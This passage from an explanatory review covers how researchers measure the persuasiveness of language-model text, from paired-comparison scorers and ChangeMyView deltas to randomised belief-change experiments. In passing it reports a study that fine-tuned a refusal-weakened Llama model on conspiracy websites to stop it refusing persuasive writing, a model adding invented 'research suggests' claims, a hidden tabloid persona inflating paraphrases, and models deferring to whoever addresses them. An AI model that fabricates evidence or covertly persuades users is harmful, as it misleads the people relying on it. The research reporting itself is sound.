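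When the researchers asked for a paraphrase without mentioning persuasion, all five models reduced the persuasive language on average. Human annotators confirmed this for a batch of Llama 3's paraphrases, giving a mean score of 1.13 in favour of the originals, compared with the scorer's prediction of 0.77. But the originals were already persuasive, so a paraphrase that lost a slogan or a shocking adjective was likely to sound less persuasive. The result doesn't show how the models would change neutral text.

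A persona could reverse the effect. The researchers gave Llama 3 a standing instruction to act as a journalist for a tabloid magazine, then asked it for the same neutral paraphrases. More than half of its versions scored as more persuasive than the originals. As a journalist for a scientific magazine, it used much less persuasive language. When it acted as a right-wing politician, its paraphrases were more persuasive the more extreme the persona was, and only the centre-right politician toned the texts down on average. A company that builds a writing tool could set such a persona without telling its users, who would think they were getting a plain paraphrase.

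*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) used the scorer to rank fifteen newer models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on how much more persuasive they made 230 texts from Persuasive-Pairs. The models ranked in almost the same order on random halves of the texts, with a reliability of 0.99. More capable models tended to rank higher (a correlation of 0.58).

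A consistent ranking can still poorly predict how models rank on other kinds of persuasion. Dementaviciute and colleagues ran eight other automated tests, most of which had the models try to persuade another language model in conversation or debate. The ranking from the rewriting test correlated at 0.54 with the average ranking from the rest. Across all pairs of the eight tests that proved reliable, the average correlation was only 0.25.

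### Messages to women and men

A single score shows which of two texts sounds more persuasive, but not how their styles differ. *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (Pauli, Barrett and colleagues, 2026) instead compares pairs of texts on 19 categories, including appeals to logic and emotion, politeness and directness. Two categories come from social psychology. "Agentic" language stresses achievement and independence, while "communal" language stresses warmth and relationships.

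Thirteen models answered pairs of requests that differed only in the recipient's gender. For example, one request was for a message asking a female coworker to swap lunch shifts, and the other changed the coworker to a man. There were 150 requests for personal messages and 150 for political arguments. GPT-4o then compared the two replies to each pair on every category, using a scale from −3 to 3.

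Model judges sometimes favour a text because of its position, so the researchers ran every comparison twice and combined the results:

score = (a − b) / 2

Here a is the judge's score when the reply for a woman comes first, and b is its score when the reply for a man comes first. If the judge gives +2 and then −1, the combined score is 1.5 towards the reply for a woman. If it gives +2 both times, it has favoured whichever text came first, and the combined score is 0.

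Across all the models, replies for women were generally more emotional, polite, affectionate and communal, while replies for men were more direct and agentic and relied more on logic. In tests with GPT-5 mini, this pattern largely held in 15 languages besides English. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 refused so many of the requests for political arguments that the researchers left them out of that half of the study, which also excluded GPT-5 mini.

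People who compared Llama 3.3's replies saw the same pattern on average when they answered two simpler questions, one about warmth and emotion and one about directness and facts. However, they agreed very little about individual pairs, with alpha as low as 0.09. This can happen if most pairs barely differ, because each choice is then close to random and a slight overall tendency only shows up across 150 pairs. The study is therefore good evidence about the models' habits but weak evidence about any one message.

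The researchers did not test which style works better on women or on men. The replies also differed in their arguments as well as their style, and one argument may be better than the other. For example, when Llama 3.3 generated arguments for lowering the voting age to 16, the reply to women mentioned policies on education and reproductive rights, while the reply to men mentioned that many 16-year-olds already work and pay taxes.

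### Holding the content fixed

Strong results can justify strong language, but if a scientist writes that a method "transforms" a field, a word list will count the verb whether the claim is exaggerated or accurate. In *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style*, Qiu, Chen and Li (2025) tried to separate style from content by comparing each text with other texts about the same findings. They applied the method to the abstracts (opening summaries) of 8,485 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.

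A language model first extracted the methods, experiments and results from each paper. A model then used this material to write 30 new abstracts, each in the voice of a different persona, including an overly cautious statistician, a sleep-deprived PhD student and well-known researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton. Each new abstract had to be within 15 words of the original's length. GPT-4o compared the original with each new abstract and chose which of the two overclaimed more.

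An original that "wins" most of these comparisons is bolder than most other ways of describing the same work. But sounding bolder than the cautious statistician is easy, so the researchers also needed to know how bold each persona was. They had GPT-4o compare every persona with every other on 20 papers, which took 8,700 comparisons, and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the results. This model gives each text or writer a positive strength, π, and assumes that the chance of i beating j is:

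P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

Suppose the cautious, moderate and bold versions of the library appeal have strengths of 1, 3 and 9. The moderate version should beat the cautious one 3 times in 4, since 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75, and the bold version should beat the moderate one equally often, since 9 / (9 + 3) is also 0.75. The model also predicts that the bold version should beat the cautious one 9 times in 10, although nobody has compared those two.

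Researchers can estimate a strength for each text and rank them all without comparing every pair. The dataset in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026), for example, contains 1,271 arguments and 13,952 comparisons, less than 2 percent of the roughly 807,000 possible pairs. This method assumes that all the texts can be placed on a single scale. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of strengths can reproduce their choices.

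Qiu and colleagues report the logarithm of the strength, so equal steps on the scale multiply the odds of winning by the same factor. A text one point above another should beat it about 73 percent of the time. If a text wins all 30 of its comparisons, its best-fitting strength is infinite. To avoid this, the researchers assumed in advance that extreme scores are unlikely, which pulls such a text's score towards the middle.

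To check the scores, the researchers split the personas at random into two groups of 15 and scored the papers with each group. The two sets of scores had an average rank correlation of 0.89. They also asked 42 people with computer science degrees to judge 69 of the pairs, and the majority judgment matched GPT-4o's on 88.4 percent of them.

The scores were almost uncorrelated with the conference reviewers' grades for the papers (r = −0.015), but they did predict later attention. Among papers with the same average grade, year and subfield, one extra point of rhetorical strength was associated with about 25 more citations, three more mentions in news outlets and blogs, and two or three more tweets. One extra point in the reviewers' average grade was associated with about 89 more citations.

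Qiu and colleagues suggest that reviewers read the whole paper while other people often see little more than the abstract. That is plausible, but the citation result doesn't show that bold abstracts lead to more citations, because the researchers did not adjust for how well known the authors or their institutions were. Well-known laboratories may write more boldly and also get more citations for the same work. Testing whether the style itself matters would require assigning bold and cautious abstracts at random.

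Average rhetorical strength fell slightly between 2018 and 2022 and rose sharply after 2023. The researchers attribute most of the rise to AI writing tools. They sorted 2,000 abstracts from 2024 and 2025 into ten groups by rhetorical strength and used an existing method to estimate how much of the text in each group came from language models. The estimate was 9.0 percent for the mildest group and 20.9 percent for the boldest. It stayed below 1 percent in every group of older abstracts, so bold writing alone doesn't produce a high estimate.

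Two-thirds of the personas wrote more boldly than the original authors, which fits the idea that language models inflate scientific prose. But authors who like bold claims may be quicker to use AI tools, and comparing the groups can't rule that out.

The method holds content only partly fixed, because all 30 personas receive the same material but choose what to include. Qiu and colleagues give three persona-written abstracts of their own paper as examples. The abstract by a cautious mid-career academic includes the finding that rhetorical strength was largely unrelated to reviewers' grades, while the one by an ambitious assistant professor omits it, so the two differ in content as well as style.

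The original abstract may differ even more because its authors, unlike the personas, could draw on the whole paper. GPT-4o had only the two abstracts to judge which one overclaimed, so it could not check either against the results. Its instructions also concerned sensational and exaggerated claims, which are only one kind of persuasive language. A charity appeal that tells one child's story in plain words might score low on this scale but high on the Persuasive-Pairs scale.

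### Limits of the comparisons

Only 18 annotators contributed to the final dataset used to train the Persuasive-Pairs scorer. All were native English speakers in the UK or the US with a degree in the arts or humanities. The researchers chose them because they expected people with this background to be good at analysing texts. People without that training may overlook devices that these annotators noticed.

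A few of the 18 also made most of the judgments. One completed 24 batches, and the dataset fills only about 30 batches of 90 pairs, so that person must have judged roughly four pairs in five. The scorer therefore partly reflects one person's view of what counts as persuasive language.

Length is harder to control. When Pauli and colleagues built the dataset, they asked models for rewrites of similar length, but the results weren't always similar, and they tended to be longer when the models were asked to be more persuasive. When they lifted the length limit for GPT-4, its rewrites scored as much more persuasive. They then ran their benchmark without a limit, so some of the differences between models may come from how much each one wrote.

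It isn't clear whether researchers should remove the effect of length, because a longer text has room for more persuasive language. Annotators can be right to notice this, but they would be wrong to assume that the longer text must be more persuasive. Dementaviciute and colleagues found that removing the effect of length barely changed their ranking of the fifteen models (a correlation of 0.93 with the original ranking). Length therefore doesn't explain which models rank highest, though it could still affect the score of a particular pair.

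A model can also make a text sound more persuasive by adding claims. One original text in Persuasive-Pairs is a Reddit comment claiming that a man named Jerome would get a longer prison sentence than one named Brandon because of racism. In its more persuasive version, Llama 3 added that "research suggests" this, though the comment had cited no research. All three annotators chose the rewrite, but they had not been asked to check whether the research exists. Pauli and colleagues did not examine how often the models invented information, but they warn that it can happen.

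Toning a text down can also change its meaning. In one presidential debate, a candidate said that American weakness "weakens the whole free world". In GPT-4's less persuasive version, it "could potentially impact the free world". This is duller, but it is also a weaker claim, so a style score for such a pair partly measures a difference in content.

None of these comparisons measures readers' views. Annotators for Persuasive-Pairs had instructions to look for an attempt to persuade and to ignore whether the text persuaded them. To learn whether texts with higher scores have larger effects on readers, researchers have to show the texts to people and measure how they respond.

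In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to make 20 predictions each, either about whether students would pass a class or about whether people earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction. One group saw nothing else, and each of the other three also saw explanations in one style: neutral, persuasive, or full of propaganda and logical fallacies. The researchers used the Persuasive-Pairs scorer, among other measures, to check that the three styles differed.

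People followed the AI's prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it came alone. More persuasive language didn't increase reliance further, and reliance seemed to decline with the propaganda style. The style made no clear difference to how often people were right, but with only 80 people for each style, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

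## Judging in advance which message will persuade

Testing a message on readers takes time and money, and a campaign with thirty drafts can rarely afford to test them all. Asking people which draft is best is cheaper, but the answer depends on what "best" means. The library campaign could show residents the plain sentence about Sunday closing and the rhetorical rewrite, and ask which one uses more persuasive language, as Pauli and colleagues asked their annotators. It could also ask which one is more convincing, or which one would change their own minds.

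The same resident may give a different answer to each of these questions. She might see that the rewrite uses more persuasive language, find the plain sentence more convincing because it gives the reason for the closure, and say that neither would change her mind because she already wants the library open. Only the question about changing her mind is about an effect on her, and her answer is a guess about how she would react.

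### Rating scales and paired judgements

Researchers who design health campaigns often measure perceived effectiveness with a short questionnaire. People read a message and rate how far they agree with several statements about it, usually on a five- or seven-point scale, and the researcher averages their ratings. The statements vary a great deal. *Can I Influence You?*, which presents one such scale, lists items from earlier ones. Some concern whether a message is "logical", "plausible" or "believable", and others whether it would "influence me" or make the reader reconsider their behaviour. A smoker can find a leaflet logical and believable and still not intend to quit.

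Researchers distinguish message perceptions, which concern the message itself ("This ad was easy to understand"), from effects perceptions, which concern the reader's own behaviour ("This message discourages me from wanting to smoke"). People who score a message highly on one tend to score it highly on the other. *The perceived effectiveness of persuasive messages* (Dillard and Ye, 2008) found in samples of 155 students and 100 other people that judgements of a message's overall impact were distinct from judgements of its particular attributes, but that a single general impression might underlie both.

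Other researchers ask people to compare two arguments and choose the more convincing one. Ivan Habernal and Iryna Gurevych used such pairs in 2016 to study what makes arguments in online debates convincing. Comparing arguments has the same practical advantages as comparing texts for persuasive language, and researchers can also turn the choices into a ranking. But judgments of convincingness depend more on the rater's opinions. If one argument supports Sunday opening and the other opposes it, a rater may choose the side she already agrees with. Both arguments in a pair should therefore support the same conclusion.

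### Do better-rated messages persuade more?

The best-known evidence for such ratings is *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* (Dillard, Weber and Vail, 2007), which combined 40 results from earlier studies. People who rated a message as more effective tended to have attitudes closer to the ones it recommended, with a correlation of 0.41.

That figure includes a correction for measurement error. Imprecise scales make a relationship look weaker than it is, so researchers divide the observed correlation by a number that reflects how reliable the two scales are:

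corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of scale 1 × reliability of scale 2)

For example, if two scales each have a reliability of 0.8 and their observed correlation is 0.33, the corrected correlation is 0.33 / 0.8, or about 0.41.

Dillard and colleagues concluded that the ratings are valuable for planning campaigns, but asked whether the ratings might be biased and whether they cause persuasion or merely accompany it. *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?* examined the question of cause in two surveys about fear appeals, with 202 and 204 people. The data fitted better with the idea that judging a message effective leads to persuasion than with the reverse. But each survey collected its data at a single time, so it is hard to establish which came first.

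O'Keefe then checked whether the ratings identify the more effective message, which is what campaigns use them for. In 2018 he reviewed 151 comparisons between two messages for which researchers had both ratings and a measure of persuasion. The better-rated message was more effective in 58 percent of them. Guessing would be right half the time on average, and over 151 comparisons it would usually be right between 42 and 58 percent of the time, so O'Keefe could not rule out that the ratings were no better. Across 35 studies, the average rank correlation between messages' ratings and their effects was −0.05, which is practically zero.

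The correlation of 0.41 compares people, while O'Keefe compared messages, so these results don't necessarily contradict it. Suppose three people read message A and three others read message B. Each person rates their message out of ten, and a researcher measures how many points their attitude shifts towards the message's position.

| | Ratings | Average rating | Attitude shifts | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
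| Message A | 5, 6, 7 | 6 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 |
| Message B | 4, 5, 6 | 5 | 2, 3, 4 | 3 |

Within each message, the readers who gave higher ratings shifted their views more. Across all six readers, the correlation between rating and shift is about 0.45, slightly higher than in the 2007 analysis. But message B persuades more than message A despite its lower average rating, so a campaign that chose by average rating would pick the wrong message.

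The average rating over all six readers is 5.5 and the average shift is 2.5. Subtracting these averages from each reader's rating and shift, multiplying the two results, and adding up the products for all six readers gives a total of 2.5. Dividing that total by 5.5, a measure of how widely the ratings and shifts spread, gives the correlation of 0.45. Differences between people who read the same message contribute +4 to the total, and the difference between the two messages contributes −1.5. The correlation is therefore positive even though the message with the higher average rating had the lower average shift.

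O'Keefe set out this argument in 2019 and concluded that no correlation between individuals' ratings and their attitudes, however strong, can establish which message is better. He had made the mistake himself a year earlier, when he wrote that a strong correlation across all the readers of two messages would support the ratings. Some studies that researchers cited in favour of the ratings could not have tested them. In one, every participant saw the same three advertisements and booklet about HIV testing, so the study could not compare one message's effect with another's.

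O'Keefe also suggested why the correlation between individuals is usually positive. A smoker who has already set a date to quit is likely to find an antismoking advertisement convincing, while one who has no wish to quit is likely to find it stupid. If six months later the first has quit and the second has not, their ratings will have "predicted" quitting even if the advertisement affected neither of them. Several studies fit this account. Smokers who gave antismoking advertisements higher ratings were more likely to have tried to quit before, and people who had already had the HPV vaccine gave better ratings to messages recommending it. If O'Keefe is right, the ratings are a better guide to who is ready to change than to which message would change them.

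Defenders of the ratings responded in the same year as his review. Joseph Cappella, another communication scholar, argued that they are a reliable, valid and efficient measure of persuasiveness. Kevin Davis and Jennifer Duke pointed to the success of real public health campaigns, though O'Keefe replied that their argument again relied on correlations between individuals.

*Examining the longitudinal relationship between perceived and actual message effectiveness* (Ma, Gottfredson and colleagues, 2024) reports a later randomised trial in which 1,514 American adolescents watched either advertisements against vaping or control videos three times over three weeks. The advertisements got higher ratings than the control videos at the first visit, and the adolescents who saw them were less susceptible to vaping at the end. Viewers' ratings of how the videos would affect them (effects perceptions)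 statistically accounted for the whole difference between the groups, while their ratings of the videos themselves (message perceptions) accounted for only a small part. This suggests that it is better to ask people whether an advertisement would change what they do than whether it is a good advertisement.

*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, which used ratings to measure how persuasive political advertisements were, cites the trial as evidence against the critics. But the evidence is limited, because the trial only tested whether ratings could distinguish advertisements against vaping from control videos. A campaign already knows that its advertisement should persuade people more than a control video would. It needs to know which of two advertisements to run, and the trial didn't test whether ratings can predict that. Also, although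 the adolescents were randomly assigned to videos, their existing views could still affect their ratings. Those who were already put off by vaping may have rated the advertisements higher, as O'Keefe's smoker did.

O'Keefe's figure of 58 percent may somewhat understate the ratings' accuracy. When two messages have almost the same effect, chance often determines which one does better in an experiment, and no rating could predict that. The ratings may be more accurate when one message is much better than the other. Even so, his argument about correlations is sound, and anyone who uses ratings to choose between messages needs evidence that the ratings rank them correctly.

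A campaign can also measure readers' attitudes after they read each draft instead of asking them to rate it. This is useful only if the draft that changes attitudes most also changes behaviour most. In a later paper, *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, O'Keefe compared results from 317 studies of 22 ways to vary a message and found that the messages' relative effectiveness was very similar whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. A campaign can therefore run a small experiment on attitudes instead of a much harder one on behaviour, though it still needs enough people to detect the difference between the drafts.

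### Experts' forecasts

A campaign might ask professionals to predict which message will persuade, since they have seen many succeed or fail. In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) compared forecasts with the measured effects of 172 messages about 21 political issues. To measure those effects, they showed some people messages on three issues and a control group none, then asked both groups for their opinions.

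AlphaGalileo's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* describes a study in which 1,524 political practitioners and 21,247 members of the public predicted how well political messages would work. Both groups did little better than guessing, although 91 percent of the practitioners said they were directly involved in developing messages. The public also overestimated how easily other people could be persuaded.

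Practitioners may find it hard to learn from experience because they rarely see a single message tested on its own. A candidate who wins may have had a good slogan, a weak opponent or a strong economy. General theories of persuasion don't seem to solve this problem. Hewitt, Lubin, Hamidian and colleagues (2024) analysed 146 experiments in which American campaigns had tested 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 people. The advertisements' effects differed by small but meaningful amounts. Common theories about what makes advertising persuasive predicted those differences only weakly, and their accuracy depended on the context.

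### Deltas on ChangeMyView

Users of the forum ChangeMyView report which arguments changed their minds. Someone posts an opinion with their reasons, and other people reply with objections. If a reply changes the poster's view, the poster answers it with a delta (Δ). Researchers can compare a reply that earned a delta with one from the same discussion that did not.

A delta comes closer to measuring an effect than a rating does, because the poster really held the opinion and says it has changed. Comparing two replies to the same post also keeps the reader the same, unlike comparing different people's ratings. But the poster reports the change publicly, and nobody measures it. A delta looks the same whether the poster has abandoned the opinion or conceded one small point, and it doesn't show whether the change lasted.

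A missing delta is even harder to interpret. The poster may have found the reply unconvincing, may have changed their mind only after a longer exchange with its author, or may not have read it. A poster who has already given a delta for an argument may not give another when a second person makes the same point. The deltas in these datasets also record only the poster's reaction, so a reply that didn't persuade the poster could have persuaded many people who read the discussion without commenting.

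The posters are unusual too, since they have invited strangers to argue with them. An argument that persuades the posters may fail with a resident who receives an unsolicited leaflet. Reddit's users also tend to be young, English-speaking and interested in politics. The replies were not randomly assigned, so one may have succeeded partly because it arrived early or because its writer was better informed.

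### Language models as simulated readers

If a language model could predict these reactions, campaigns could test thousands of drafts without recruiting anyone. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, tested eight models on 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView. In each pair, one reply had earned a delta without further discussion and the other had not. The models saw one reply at a time, with instructions to answer as the original poster and say whether it had changed their view.

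The models agreed only slightly with the real posters, with kappa ranging from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 agreed with the posters 58.9 percent of the time. Random guessing would have produced 50 percent agreement, because half of the replies had earned a delta.

The models made different kinds of mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted 84 percent of the replies that had earned a delta, but also 75 percent of those that had not. GLM-4.7 was much stricter and rejected 62 percent of the successful replies. Still, the models agreed with one another much more than any of them agreed with people. Taking a vote among several models would therefore probably preserve the errors they share.

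When the researchers asked the models to predict the poster's reaction as outside observers instead of playing the poster, all eight predicted persuasion less often. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite now predicted that only 24 percent of the successful replies and 17 percent of the others would persuade the poster. Its overall accuracy hardly changed, because it accepted fewer unsuccessful replies but rejected more successful ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that models playing the poster tend to give in to whoever is addressing them. People usually make the opposite error, expecting messages to influence others more than themselves. A researcher who used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to estimate how many residents a leaflet would persuade could thus get a high or a low number depending on how they phrased the request.

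The researchers also looked at which features of a reply were associated with success. Longer replies and replies with links did better with both posters and models. Replies that introduced new vocabulary did better with posters, while replies that stayed close to the original post's wording did better with models. Confident words such as "certainly" were associated with slightly more success among posters but made no clear difference with models. The researchers did not vary these features, so links may be associated with success simply because careful writers tend to include them.

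Some of the reported contrasts are less secure. Purely emotional replies persuaded 42 percent of posters but only 24 percent of models on average, which Chen and colleagues interpret as models giving too little weight to emotion. But only about 1 percent of the replies, roughly 60, were purely emotional. They also report that models favour bullet points and numbered lists more than people do, although the estimated effect was almost the same for both. The effect was statistically significant only for the models, but that analysis pooled the answers of all eight models and so had far more data.

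In *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies*, Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues (2026) gave models the easier task of picking the winning argument from a pair. They used 4,263 pairs from ChangeMyView, each with a successful and an unsuccessful argument that shared much of their vocabulary. A model shown both arguments at once tended to choose the second regardless of content, so the researchers had the models score each argument separately on a scale of 1 to 10 and took the higher-scoring one as the predicted winner.

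When they scored the argument alone, the five models picked the winner in 54 to 57 percent of the 807 test pairs. Seeing the original post as well raised this to 59 to 62 percent. In the most elaborate version, the models analysed each argument for six broad persuasion strategies and scored each strategy separately, and a small neural network trained on other pairs combined the scores. This version was right in 61 to 65 percent of cases, with OpenAI's o3 doing best.

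The strategy scores seem to improve accuracy only slightly. With 807 pairs, each accuracy figure is uncertain by about plus or minus 3 points, and for some models the improvement over simply showing the original post was smaller than that. Even in the best result, the wrong argument ranked first more than a third of the time. Most of these models are from 2024, and newer ones may do better. But ChangeMyView discussions have been public for years, so some of them, including the deltas, could have been in the models' training data.

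Labruna and colleagues also predicted readers' ratings in Anthropic's 2024 persuasion study, and donations after conversations in which one person urged another to give to charity. Their trained network was far more accurate than untrained models that were asked for a number. For donations, its typical error was 4.63, compared with more than 100 for the untrained models. But the network had learned from 711 other conversations roughly how much people give. A method that always predicted the average donation would have the same advantage without detecting persuasion.

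### Agreement with raters

Model judges perform much better when tested against human raters' judgements than against actual changes of opinion. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 mini to judge arguments for banning single-use plastics. To check its judgements, the researchers asked 288 people to choose between two arguments in each of 10 pairs, drawn from a pool of 50. The model chose the same argument as the majority in 72 percent of the pairs.

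The people themselves hardly agreed. Two raters who saw the same pair made the same choice only 56 percent of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.118. A model can match the majority better than the raters match one another because each pair had nearly 60 raters, and with that many, individual differences partly cancel out. Suppose 67 percent of people prefer one argument in every pair. Two people chosen at random will then make the same choice about 56 percent of the time:

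0.67² + 0.33² = 0.56

But each rater will agree with the majority 67 percent of the time, so the model's 72 percent is only a little better than a typical rater's score. With just 50 pairs, the model's figure is also uncertain by about 12 points in either direction. Bamberger and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by leaving out one rater at a time. In 84 percent of cases, the model matched the remaining raters at least as well as the omitted rater did.

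This supports using GPT-5 mini in place of one more rater, at least for arguments about plastic. It doesn't show that the model can identify the argument that changes more minds, because the raters may not be able to either. Suppose the library campaign has ten pairs of leaflets and knows from an experiment which leaflet in each pair persuades more. Raters choose the more persuasive leaflet in five pairs, no better than chance. A model agrees with the raters on nine of the ten pairs. If the raters were right about the remaining pair, the model is right about four pairs, and if they were wrong, it is right about six. The campaign can therefore learn almost nothing about which leaflets work from the model's 90 percent agreement with the raters.

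If a model predicted effects much better than people do, its predictions would often differ from theirs. Researchers who tested it against human ratings would count its predictions as mistakes wherever the model was right and people were wrong. To find out whether a judge can predict persuasion, researchers need to compare its choices with the measured effect of each message, as O'Keefe did with human ratings.

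Differences between what a model judge prefers and what persuades readers matter more when researchers use the judge to search for better arguments as well as to grade existing ones. Bamberger and colleagues generated 5,000 arguments on a topic, used model judges' preferences to learn which combinations of content and structure scored well, and then wrote new arguments to match. The new arguments beat randomly chosen ones in 78.7 percent of comparisons, but a model judged those comparisons too. If the judge gives high scores to a feature that doesn't persuade readers, such a search will produce more of it. The researchers did not test whether the winning arguments change anyone's beliefs, and they leave that to future work.

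## Randomised experiments that measure changed beliefs

The library campaign could measure its leaflet's effect on readers by asking residents for their opinion, giving half of them the leaflet and then asking everyone again. Most experiments on how well language models persuade people follow this plan. Researchers randomly assign people to receive the persuasive text or join the control group, then compare how much the two groups' answers change.

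Suppose 1,000 residents rate their support for the extra library money from 0 to 100. Half then read the leaflet and the other half read about recycling.

| | Average before | Average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the leaflet | 52 | 60 | +8 |
| Read about recycling | 50 | 53 | +3 |

Support rose by 8 points among people who read the leaflet, but it also rose by 3 points among people who didn't. Perhaps the first question got everyone thinking about the library. Comparing only the final averages gives a difference of 7 points, but the leaflet group was already 2 points ahead at the start. Subtracting one group's change from the other's deals with both problems:

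effect = (60 − 52) − (53 − 50) = 5

Many researchers use regression instead, which accounts for how well the first rating predicts the second. If each extra point at the start goes with 0.9 extra points at the end, the leaflet group's head start explains 1.8 of the 7 points, which leaves an effect of 5.2 points.

Random assignment works even without a first rating. Collecting one mainly improves precision, because people's opinions about the library differ far more than a leaflet is likely to change them. With a standard deviation of 25 and 500 people in each group, the difference between the final averages has a margin of error of about 3.1 points. If the first and second ratings correlate at 0.8, adjusting for the first reduces this to about 1.9 points. Without the first rating, the campaign would need nearly three times as many people for the same precision.

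### Anthropic's 2024 study

*Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024), by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is an early example of the before-and-after design. Participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read a roughly 250-word argument for it, and rated the claim again. Three people read each argument. The researchers chose 56 claims on topics such as online content moderation and the ethics of space exploration because they expected people to hold less settled views on these than on familiar political disputes.

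Newer Claude models generally persuaded people more than older ones of the same size class. Arguments by Claude 3 Opus, the best model in the study, persuaded readers slightly less than human-written arguments did, but the difference could be due to chance. The human writers weren't experts in persuasion, though the most persuasive of them earned a bonus.

As a control, participants read arguments against indisputable facts, such as the temperature at which water freezes. Their answers hardly changed, so inattention and random clicking probably had little effect on the averages. But someone who wants to seem open-minded may change their rating by a point on the ethics of space exploration while still agreeing that water freezes at 0°C. The control therefore doesn't measure how much opinions on the other topics would have changed without a persuasive argument.

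Anthropic also tried to replace the participants with models, but the models' scores didn't correlate well with people's. The researchers suggested that the models might favour their own arguments, agree too readily with whatever they read, or lack the judgement the task requires. Newer models still have this problem. Chen and colleagues found only slight agreement between them and real ChangeMyView posters.

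### Choosing a control

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, October 2026) shows how much can depend on the control group. In the study, 835 Americans read texts on ten divisive issues and rated each issue before and after. People who read GPT-4's arguments, which it had tailored to their age, politics and personal values, moved by an average of 0.055 on the study's scale. People who read neutral texts moved by 0.056, and without them as a comparison GPT-4 would have seemed mildly persuasive.

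Neutral texts can also change minds if they tell people something new. Comparing a persuasive text with a neutral one then measures only how much advocacy adds to the effect of the information, as does comparing the rewritten library sentence with the plain one.

The study's main purpose was to find which stages of training make a model more persuasive. The researchers took a version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with weakened refusals and first trained it on conspiracy websites, mainly so that it would stop refusing to write persuasive text. Its arguments then moved readers by 0.103. Further training on the claims and arguments from Anthropic's 2024 study, which Anthropic had released for research on measuring persuasion, raised this to 0.178, an improvement of 0.30 standard deviations.

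A third stage used pairs of arguments for the same claim, one of which had moved readers much further than the other. This raised the average only to 0.185, an increase that could easily be due to chance. The increase may have been small because so few people had read each argument that the "better" one in a pair often scored higher by luck.

Dalmiere and colleagues did not preregister (publicly record) their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data. They also report that the effect of training depended on people's starting attitudes, but their detailed estimates are hard to reconcile with the averages. The estimates put GPT-4 well ahead of the neutral texts for a typical participant, even though the two averages are almost identical.

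When persuasion takes place in conversation, the control group usually has a conversation too. Otherwise, researchers couldn't separate the effect of the arguments from that of talking to a friendly chatbot. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, measures persuasion as the difference between participants' average opinion after the conversation and that of a control group who had no persuasive conversation. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations about feminism, used a different control, in which participants recorded a short statement of their own views. This accounts for any change that comes from thinking the issue through.

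### Issues, starting attitudes and guessing the purpose

The choice of issue can affect the results as much as the choice of persuader. In the study by Dalmiere and colleagues, opinions moved by 0.22 on whether Washington, DC and Puerto Rico should become states, but by only 0.017 on whether social networks make people stupid. Most people have some experience of social networks and may already have made up their minds. Two teams testing the same model could therefore reach very different conclusions about its persuasiveness if one used statehood and the other used social networks.

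People also have less room to move when they start near the end of the scale. A resident who rates the library 95 out of 100 can raise that rating by only 5 points. If many participants start there, the average effect will be small, and two leaflets of very different quality may seem equally persuasive. Researchers can avoid this by recruiting people with middling views, but then they learn nothing about committed supporters and opponents.

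A coarse scale creates a similar problem. Most participants in Anthropic's study either kept their first answer or moved up one point on the seven-point scale, and anyone who had become only slightly more favourable had no way to report it. People may also stick to their first answer to look consistent, which is known as anchoring. To reduce this, *The AI's Poker Face* asked only one question about feminism and placed it among "distractor" questions about social media and climate change.

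The opposite worry is that participants will guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. A resident who rates the library, reads a leaflet praising it and is then asked to rate it again can easily guess the study's purpose. But in a test by Mummolo and Peterson with more than 12,000 participants, cited in *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), telling people the hypothesis made no difference to the measured effects.

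*How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), a field experiment during the 2024 US elections, used another check for whether participants gave answers to please the researchers. Most participants had correctly guessed that the study concerned creators' effects on political attitudes. The researchers compared participants' claims to have voted with official records and found that 28 percent had claimed a vote they never cast. If participants were trying to please the researchers, those who had falsely claimed to vote should have shown larger effects than the rest, but the effects were nearly the same.

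### From parity with people to a lead over experts

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants, and its results suggest that models and people were about equally persuasive. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in favour of the models, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. The models were compared with human persuaders rather than with a control group, so a difference near zero doesn't mean they failed to persuade anyone.

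The average also combines studies with very different results. An estimated 76 percent of the variation between results reflects real differences rather than chance (the I² statistic). Some studies used single messages by GPT-3, while others used conversations with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most measured attitudes, but two of the 12 results were ratings of perceived effectiveness, which O'Keefe found to be a poor guide to which message persuades more.

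Hölbling and colleagues could explain most of this variation with three factors: the model, the topic, and whether people had a conversation or read one message. But the analysis estimated six numbers from only 12 results, so it would probably have fitted well even if the factors didn't matter, and the researchers themselves warn of overfitting. The analysis also implied that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were more persuasive than GPT-4 once the other factors were equal, which is hard to believe. Their search ended in May 2025, so the average excludes models released later.

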